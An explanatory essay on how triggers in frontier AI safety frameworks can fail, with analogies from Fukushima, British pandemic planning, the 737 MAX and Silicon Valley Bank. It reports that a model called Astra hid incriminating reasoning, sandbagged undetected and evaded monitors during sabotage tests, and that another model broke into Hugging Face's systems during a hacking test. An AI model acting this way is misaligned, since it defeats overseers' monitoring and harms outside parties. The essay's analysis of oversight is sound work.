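# Scenarios that would defeat the triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks

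## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what sets their safeguards off?

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company explains how it will find out whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, and what it will do if they could. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. The companies have in mind harms on the scale of a biological attack, the disabling of critical computer systems, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

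Frontier safety frameworks are based on if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the company will put protections in place before it goes further. The trigger, in the "if" half, is an observable condition that obliges the company to make an assessment, add a safeguard or stop. Very often it is a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a person with basic scientific training create a known biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filtering a model's answers, limiting who may use it, monitoring its behaviour, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

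This design is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. A company also need not slow down over abilities its models lack. But a promise to act on an observation protects people only if the danger shows up in that observation early enough for someone to act. Several plausible developments would prevent that even while a company followed its framework exactly, and at least one of them occurred in 2026.

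### From a proposal to a common practice

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed responsible scaling policies. OpenAI acknowledges METR's influence in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy regulators. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed that December. Google published its first version in May 2024, according to the version history in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

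Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, at the second in a series of AI summits attended by governments and companies. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit (Paris, February 2025) and to state in it the thresholds at which risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to its existing Preparedness Framework. By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published a framework, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

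Frontier safety frameworks have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists shared features including conditions for halting development, an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, a timetable for those tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. METR adds that each policy still reflects its own approach to risk.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but the law now covers them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It differs from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in ways that matter for triggers. Its scope depends partly on legal thresholds of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The two documents also define severe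 harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, while the Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What triggers what

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. A rewrite was under way in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

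Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, by contrast, started from catastrophic outcomes. Meta considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of threat scenarios, so the same ability could count as dangerous or harmless depending on what else was available to an attacker. OpenAI credits the framework with informing its own choice of what to track.

| Framework | Domains | Trigger | Measurement | Stage of the model's life | Required response | Who decides |
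|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Described levels of ability or use; the calendar (every 3–6 months); a model significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | Tests of ability and behaviour, plus a written argument about risk | All publicly deployed models; internal models whose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed earlier ones | Risk Report or separate analysis; existing weapons safeguards stay in place or improve; further plans by threshold | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans on marginal risk |
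| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability | Automated tests with preset scores; deeper expert studies; overall judgement | Before deployment, including significant agents in internal use; during development at Critical | High: security controls, and in most domains safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | CEO or delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse |
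| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Critical Capability Level, with an alert threshold ahead of it; lower Tracked Capability Level in some domains | "Early warning evaluations", expert assessment, other evidence | Before first external deployment; later versions if materially more capable; high-risk internal use for research and misalignment levels | Response plan, weight security, deployment safeguards; a safety case at Critical levels | "The appropriate governance function" |
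| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The model gives significant help towards a listed catastrophe, or uniquely enables it | Threat modelling, tests and expert judgement | Development and release | Significant help: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Unique enablement with no adequate safeguard: stop development | Senior company leaders |

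Some of these entries need unpacking, since a good deal turns on how each company gets from a test result to a decision.

OpenAI gives a danger full treatment, as a "Tracked Category", only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path from AI to the harm, and the harm must be severe in the sense above, impossible for people to bring about with the tools of around 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the relevant ability. This last condition is reasonable, since a threshold nobody can measure is no use as a trigger, but it means that a danger without a good test gets no threshold. OpenAI puts several such dangers in a provisional group called "Research Categories". Two of them directly affect whether triggers work at all: "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, and a model's ability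 to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

Within a Tracked Category, a model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and *Critical* if it introduces a new kind with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The requirements for a High model vary by domain. In biology, the company needs security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal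 use. For AI self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls.

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it next examines a report on whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group then makes a recommendation, and the CEO or a delegate decides. Leadership may also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

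One outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls version 2 clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together and welcomes its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not state how confident it must be that a safeguard works. This criticism seems fair for the High level, where safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk and OpenAI itself judges whether they do.

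To set a Critical Capability Level, Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The two so far cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control.

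Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical level. The alert should go off early enough that no model reaches the Critical level between assessments. When a model triggers the alert, Google assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

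Google carries out the full assessment before a new model's first external deployment. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training (further training after a model has learned from its main body of data) whether the model's abilities have grown materially. It repeats the full assessment only if that growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. For misuse risks, deployment safeguards are required only at external release. For risks from automated research or misalignment, they are also required before "high-risk" internal uses, such as letting a model build security infrastructure. In either case, Google can develop a model further without deployment safeguards, but it must still judge that the model's weights are secure enough.

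### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to Risk Reports

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy was the clearest example of an if-then commitment. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were lists of specific controls, and capability thresholds that determined which list applied. The 2024 version also had an input-based trigger, which required Anthropic to comprehensively reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

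Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this structure. Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Because of what rivals do, it also separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its current protections against weapons misuse, which it promises to maintain or improve.

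The thresholds remain, in a table that lists Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations for the industry. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential. It meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The misalignment threshold applies when an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible. This threshold depends partly on how a model is used, so an unchanged model can reach it if a company gives it more access. The last threshold, for automated research, is met if Anthropic's models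 could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that looks set to accelerate further.

Anthropic's main obligation is now to publish an assessment, and crossing one of these lines no longer brings a fixed list of controls into force. Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, along with any internal model that could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those in a previous report. The report sets out the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that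 it determines is significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, or if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the relevant kinds. In the internal case, it has 30 days to do so.

The industry recommendations ask for similar arguments. For known weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Its public safety roadmap, also new in version 3, sets goals that the company will grade itself against but describes as "not hard commitments".

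One advantage of the change is that an argument can cover a danger nobody had thought of when the policy was written, which a list of controls from 2023 cannot. But outsiders can check a test score against a list more easily than they can judge the strength of an argument, and several of the new triggers go off only when Anthropic itself determines that something is significant. Anthropic partly concedes this, noting that companies' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. The policy requires external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review. Otherwise, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate, unless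 the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose.

### Danger, sign and safeguard

These triggers differ, but each is a rule of the form "when you see P, do S", where P is the sign that the company watches for and S is the safeguard it will apply. The reason for the rule is a danger, D.

Such a rule protects people under two conditions. The sign has to appear before the harm, with enough time left over to put the safeguard in place. If the company sees P at time *t*(P), needs a lead time *L* to get S working, and the harm would begin at time *t*(D), then

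*t*(P) + *L* < *t*(D).

The safeguard must also still work against the danger when it arises. A premise is any assumption about the world that a trigger relies on and that must be true for these conditions to hold. For example, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on the assumptions that a model good at real attacks will also do well on the tests, that the tests happen before the model can do damage, and that monitoring will catch a model or user who tries to do damage anyway. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but all of them could be false without any test result looking odd.

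A trigger can therefore fail in three ways:

- **Missing sign.** P never appears, although D is present.
- **Late sign.** P appears after the harm has begun, or so shortly before it that there is no time to act.
- **Spent safeguard.** P appears in good time and the company applies S, but S no longer does anything about D.

A car's fuel warning light is a trigger of this kind. D is a stranded car, P is the light, and S is a visit to the next filling station. Suppose the light comes on when there is enough diesel left for 50 kilometres. If a driver fills the tank with petrol, the sign is missing, because the light measures the amount of fuel, not its type, and stays off even though the engine is about to fail. If the stations are 80 kilometres apart, the light works as designed but comes on too late for a driver who has just passed one. If the station within range has replaced its diesel pumps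 with electric chargers, the driver arrives in time but cannot refuel.

A premise-breaking scenario is a plausible change that makes one of a framework's premises false while the framework appears to be working and everyone is obeying it. A car's fuel light, for example, is useful only if the driver can reach a station after it comes on. If stations that were once 30 kilometres apart close one after another, that may stop being true, even though the light passes every inspection and the driver follows the manual. Companies have begun to address something similar in their procedures. When OpenAI justifies a model's risks as acceptable, it undertakes to document "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

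A trigger can also fail because its threshold is in the wrong place, even though it measures the right thing. If a fuel warning light comes on with 10 kilometres of range left and stations are 30 kilometres apart, the remedy is to make it come on earlier. Frameworks have corrected thresholds in both directions. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its threshold for models able to copy and sustain themselves was too low to warrant ASL-3 safeguards, and turned it into a checkpoint for further testing. Google added the opposite kind of correction with its Tracked levels, which catch lesser risks that its Critical levels would miss.

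A rough test is to ask whether a different threshold on the same gauge would have given a useful warning. For petrol in a diesel tank, no fuel level would. The test is less clean for signs that come too late. A warning light that came on at half a tank would alert our driver on the empty road in time, but it would also be on for half of every journey, and drivers would soon ignore it. If the only threshold early enough to help is one that ordinary models cross all the time, it makes sense to treat the premise as broken and look for another sign.

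The remaining possibility is that a company ignores a trigger that has gone off. The trigger has worked in this case, so the remedy is enforcement. Anthropic's policy has several provisions for it, including anonymous reporting by staff and a roughly annual review by an outside party. By its own terms, that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could find that Anthropic had skipped a Risk Report, but a company with punctual reports would pass even if its tests no longer measured anything important.

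### The trigger that fired in August 2026

The Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework had its first real use in August 2026. Over a few days early that month, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large advances in programming and cyberattack skills. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. An ambiguous test result sets off the safeguards under a "cannot rule out" standard, but would count as reassurance if a test had to demonstrate the ability. The "cannot rule out" standard makes it less likely that a dangerous model will fail to set off the safeguards, though it doesn't help when a faulty test seems to rule the ability out.

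In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led test, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI designated it the first Critical model and released it two days later.

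The sign appeared before release. The company responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

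It is harder to say whether this was what the framework required. Version 2 calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it contains no such standard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI then halted part of the work and continued the rest under controls it was still drawing up. Those controls are arguably the safeguards that OpenAI was required to specify, but without a written Critical standard, outsiders have little to check the company's conduct against.

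In a separate incident, another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had not classified as Critical, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. After later testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the breach. OpenAI applied those safeguards at release, after the stage where the harm occurred. It also disclosed that its monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered all runs in which models used tools.

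OpenAI is now moving its triggers earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so that review comes before further training as well as before release. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These steps address triggers that fire too late. They do less about safeguards that have already been used up, and Astra gives some grounds for concern about that problem.

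One of the main protections around Astra is monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The evidence shows that Astra has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger monitoring and has also become harder to monitor. It does not show that the safeguard has failed in use, because it comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than its predecessor.

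## How have risk registers in other industries missed the event that mattered?

Nuclear operators, governments, aircraft makers and banks listed and planned for their risks long before AI companies did. Many keep a risk register, a list of identified risks with the likelihood, severity and planned response for each. Engineers also use the term "design basis" for the set of events that a plant or an aircraft must withstand. An AI safety framework resembles both because the company decides in advance which dangers count and how bad each could be, and those decisions determine the amount of protection.

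When a risk register fails badly enough, an official inquiry usually follows, and outsiders can see what the planners assumed. In the four cases below, the organisation had written down roughly the right danger, but the entry rested on a premise that turned out to be false. Fukushima's designers had allowed for tsunamis, British planners for a pandemic, Boeing for a fault in its new flight-control software, and Silicon Valley Bank for rising interest rates.

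### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company began building the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's north-east coast, in 1967. The design allowed for a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level. The International Atomic Energy Agency, in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), traced that figure to the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port in the same prefecture. The designers had no records of tsunami heights at the site itself and no evidence of past earthquakes just offshore, and they treated this lack of data as support for the low figure. At the time, assessors commonly took the worst earthquake on record in a region, made it somewhat bigger, and assumed it struck at the nearest possible point. The assessment for the first two reactors left out that margin.

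The premise was that no tsunami would be larger than those in the historical record. Earthquakes of around magnitude 9 in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings, already gave reason to doubt this, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen close to Japan. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for recalculating tsunami heights that kept the same premise. Its standard model contained no tsunami-generating earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so an engineer could apply the method correctly and still underestimate the risk. In 2009 TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 6.1 metres and raised the motors of some cooling pumps.

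TEPCO also produced a much higher estimate in a trial calculation between 2007 and 2009. It assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, using a model from Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, and got a tsunami of about 15 metres, which would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), concluded that the question needed further study. TEPCO and other utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers, whose own method had left out such earthquakes, to review the models. That review was still under way in March 2011. In the meantime, TEPCO added no protection in response to the 15-metre estimate, and NISA did not require any.

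On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the backup diesel generators started, as designed. Then a tsunami about as high as the one in the trial calculation flooded the site. Nuclear plants depend on "defence in depth", a series of protective layers, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The water disabled several layers at once because it reached the diesel generators, the seawater cooling pumps and the direct-current supply that ran the instruments and controls. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running, which helped operators bring Units 5 and 6 to a safe shutdown.

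Japanese planners had assumed that no plant would lose all power for more than a short time. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that the regulator, NISA, had told operators they need not plan for a total blackout because it thought one was unlikely and existing precautions were enough. NISA then had the operators draft the justification for this decision. TEPCO's emergency manual assumed that staff could read the reactors' instruments, but most of the instruments did not work in a blackout.

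The National Diet of Japan's commission called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had used a biased calculation to argue that such a tsunami was unlikely, yet had objected that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base safety measures on. The IAEA put more weight on a belief, shared by operators, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were too safe for an accident on this scale. The IAEA also saw no sign that the earthquake had damaged the main safety features, while the commission thought it might have damaged Unit 1, where radiation kept investigators from looking.

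### British pandemic planning

The International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) attributed both the accident and Japan's Covid-19 crisis to the same problems of risk, governance and leadership, although different parties were in power. Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic has examined the risk register itself more closely.

British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the annual chance of a flu pandemic at 3% because there had been three in the 20th century. It estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case scenario". By 2019 many people, in Britain and abroad, thought the country was among the best prepared in the world.

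The register's only other infectious disease scenario was an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. Its worst case was 200 deaths in 2014 and 2019, and in 2016 the range went up to 1,000. Officials had based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. Their expert advisers had described an outbreak of that kind as probable, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The health department still used it as the worst case. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) called this a significant error because it led planners to expect that a new disease other than flu would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

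The two entries also made opposite assumptions about whether the government could control the disease. In the SARS-like scenario, basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. In the flu scenario, no countermeasure would slow the disease, and planners prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. Nobody considered a new disease that could spread as widely as flu but that tracing might slow, so nobody planned a tracing system large enough for one.

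The paperwork made the coverage look better than it was in two ways. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, received only interim documents from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Scotland produced its own risk assessment in 2018, but its officials had taken the British one and put in Scottish population figures, so it could not reveal anything the British one had left out.

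Several people had pointed out weaknesses. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that readers would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the register unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and later told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". MERS had also been a second warning about coronaviruses.

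Covid-19 killed an estimated 230,000 people in Britain, according to The National's *UK prepared for the wrong pandemic* (2024). The government almost entirely abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy when it first faced the disease, and turned to a lockdown whose side effects it had never assessed. Partly as a result, the economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020.

Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable and "not a black swan event", and that leaving it out was a fundamental error. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that compiled the register, told the inquiry that no one could reasonably plan for everything. Her office had relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly, and it lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. This is a serious defence, and Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest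 pandemic risk. But the defence is less convincing because the missing scenario only combined the cause of one existing entry with the scale of the other. The UK government has since strengthened its risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing created the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an established airliner, and in some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

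Boeing did assess what would happen if MCAS came on when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure was supposed to be a remote possibility that might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The rating also determined how much protection the system had to have. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), set out what Boeing had assumed in arriving at it:

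- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the ordinary controls;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

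Boeing also had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the simulated tail directly. In a real aircraft, a sensor wrongly reporting a steep angle would also set off a vibrating control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots had to deal with little besides the nose going down, while pilots in the air would have to pick that problem out from several others that seemed just as urgent.

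MCAS also changed during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how it went "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later altered it to work at low speeds too. After a revision in March 2016, Boeing reassessed the hazard with pilots in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. But the NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment had examined how multiple simultaneous alerts would affect a crew.

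The FAA's rules made this easier to miss. Because the MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing had to show that the changed parts, and the areas they affected, met the standards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or the interactions between systems. Reuters quoted the review as saying that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA. The review also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about the system (Insurance Journal, 2019).

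Warnings about the assumption went back years. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry noted that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. French investigators of a 2009 Air France crash found that a series of failure messages had kept the crew from diagnosing the problem. The most specific warning came in October 2018, when a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew worked out that the aircraft was moving its own nose down, cut the power to the tail motor and landed. The captain told an engineer about the warnings he had seen.

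On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in about six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA responded by giving pilots fuller instructions, but safety still depended on how pilots reacted. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure. Flight data indicate that they cut the power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. Shortly before the crash the power appears to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

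The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review raised the broader problem that as systems grow more complex, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, so a manufacturer can comply with every regulation and still produce an unsafe aircraft.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, while its customers could withdraw their deposits at any time. To judge this risk, the bank had to assume how long the deposits would stay. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its failure. The first cause it listed was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks.

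In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank changed its model to assume that customers would keep their deposits there for longer. The measured risk fell, though the bank held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. The review found little support for the change, given how fast the deposits had grown and how little history the bank had. The bank also ran liquidity tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. When these showed a shortfall, managers switched to less conservative assumptions.

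On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after, when the authorities closed the bank. Together, the two sums were about 85% of its deposits. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took 16 days to withdraw about $19 billion before that bank failed. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were much quicker because most of their money was above the limit for deposit insurance, many of them knew one another, and they could move it online. The bank would have had months to act if its model had been accurate in 2022, but it had only about a day once the withdrawals showed it was in trouble.

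Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors recorded clear instances of mismanagement months before the collapse but did not grasp how critical the risks had become, American Banker reported in *Fed's Barr*. The Federal Reserve concluded that they had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had done too little about the ones they found. It also blamed a change in supervisory policy that had reduced standards, bankregblog noted in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

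That part of the account is open to dispute. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the review blamed a 2018 loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks when it should have looked to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own monetary tightening. The reviewers were also assessing their own institution and had less than seven weeks to do it. The Federal Reserve cautioned that longer work could lead to different conclusions. The dispute is mainly about why supervision was weak and does not affect the finding about the bank's models.

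### What the failures have in common

These cases show four patterns. Planners treat a list of scenarios as complete, a safeguard depends on a response that planners only assume will come, a system changes after it has been rated, or an organisation adjusts a measure when that measure indicates trouble. Most of the cases show more than one pattern, and AI companies' safety frameworks have features that allow all four.

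British pandemic planning is the clearest example of an incomplete list, but Japanese nuclear operators had one too. Before Fukushima, their plans for severe accidents covered internal causes, such as human error, but left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Such gaps are hard to notice from inside because each listed risk gets a budget, an official in charge and an annual update, while nobody is responsible for a missing one. Rules for admission can also create gaps. A scenario had to pass a threshold of likelihood to enter the British register, and OpenAI's Tracked Categories have to be measurable. Both rules are sensible ways to keep a list manageable, but either can exclude a risk regardless of how much harm it would do.

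Assuming that people will respond correctly to a failure lowers its severity rating, which can leave it with too few other protections. Boeing's engineers expected pilots to deal with a fault in MCAS, so they rated it less severe, and fewer other protections were in place if a crew did not respond as expected. In the SARS-like scenario, assumed contact tracing likewise kept the worst case at a few hundred deaths. AI companies also count on people and monitoring systems to notice a misbehaving model and step in. A fair test of that response would have to reproduce the conditions in which it would be needed, including the false alarms and competing problems that Boeing left out of its simulator, because a staged attack is much easier to catch without them.

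MCAS also shows that reassessing a system after a change may not be enough. Boeing reassessed the hazard in 2016 and reached the same conclusion because it still relied on the same assumptions about pilots. Small changes can also add up. If a company compares each version of a model only with the one before, it can make ten modest improvements without noticing how large the total gain is. Anthropic's rule avoids this for public releases because its test is whether a model is significantly more capable than any the company has publicly analysed. But a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable if a company connects it to more systems, just as much of what changed about MCAS was how strongly and how often it could act. A risk rating can also become wrong when the system itself hardly changes, as happened at Fukushima when knowledge of earthquakes changed.

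The fourth pattern is the hardest to judge from outside, because a measure that signals trouble is sometimes wrong and ought to be corrected. Silicon Valley Bank could cite a study of its deposits, and TEPCO could truthfully say that experts had not settled which tsunami model was right. One useful check is whether anything outside the model has changed. When the bank's measured risk fell, it had not sold bonds or found steadier customers. Another check is whether people examine good news as closely as bad. TEPCO sent the 15-metre estimate for further review and acted on the 6.1-metre one, although the lower figure depended on the more doubtful premise. Google is free to move an alert threshold that a model has set off, and it may often be right to do so, but outsiders could tell only if it published its reasons and any cases where it had moved a threshold the other way.

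Two of these patterns each match one of the three trigger failures described earlier. An incomplete list leads to a missing sign, and an assumed response that never comes is a safeguard that fails when needed. The other two patterns can produce any of the three failures. A change after the rating may weaken a safeguard or happen too quickly for a test to catch, and an adjusted measure can delay or remove a sign.

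### How far the comparison holds

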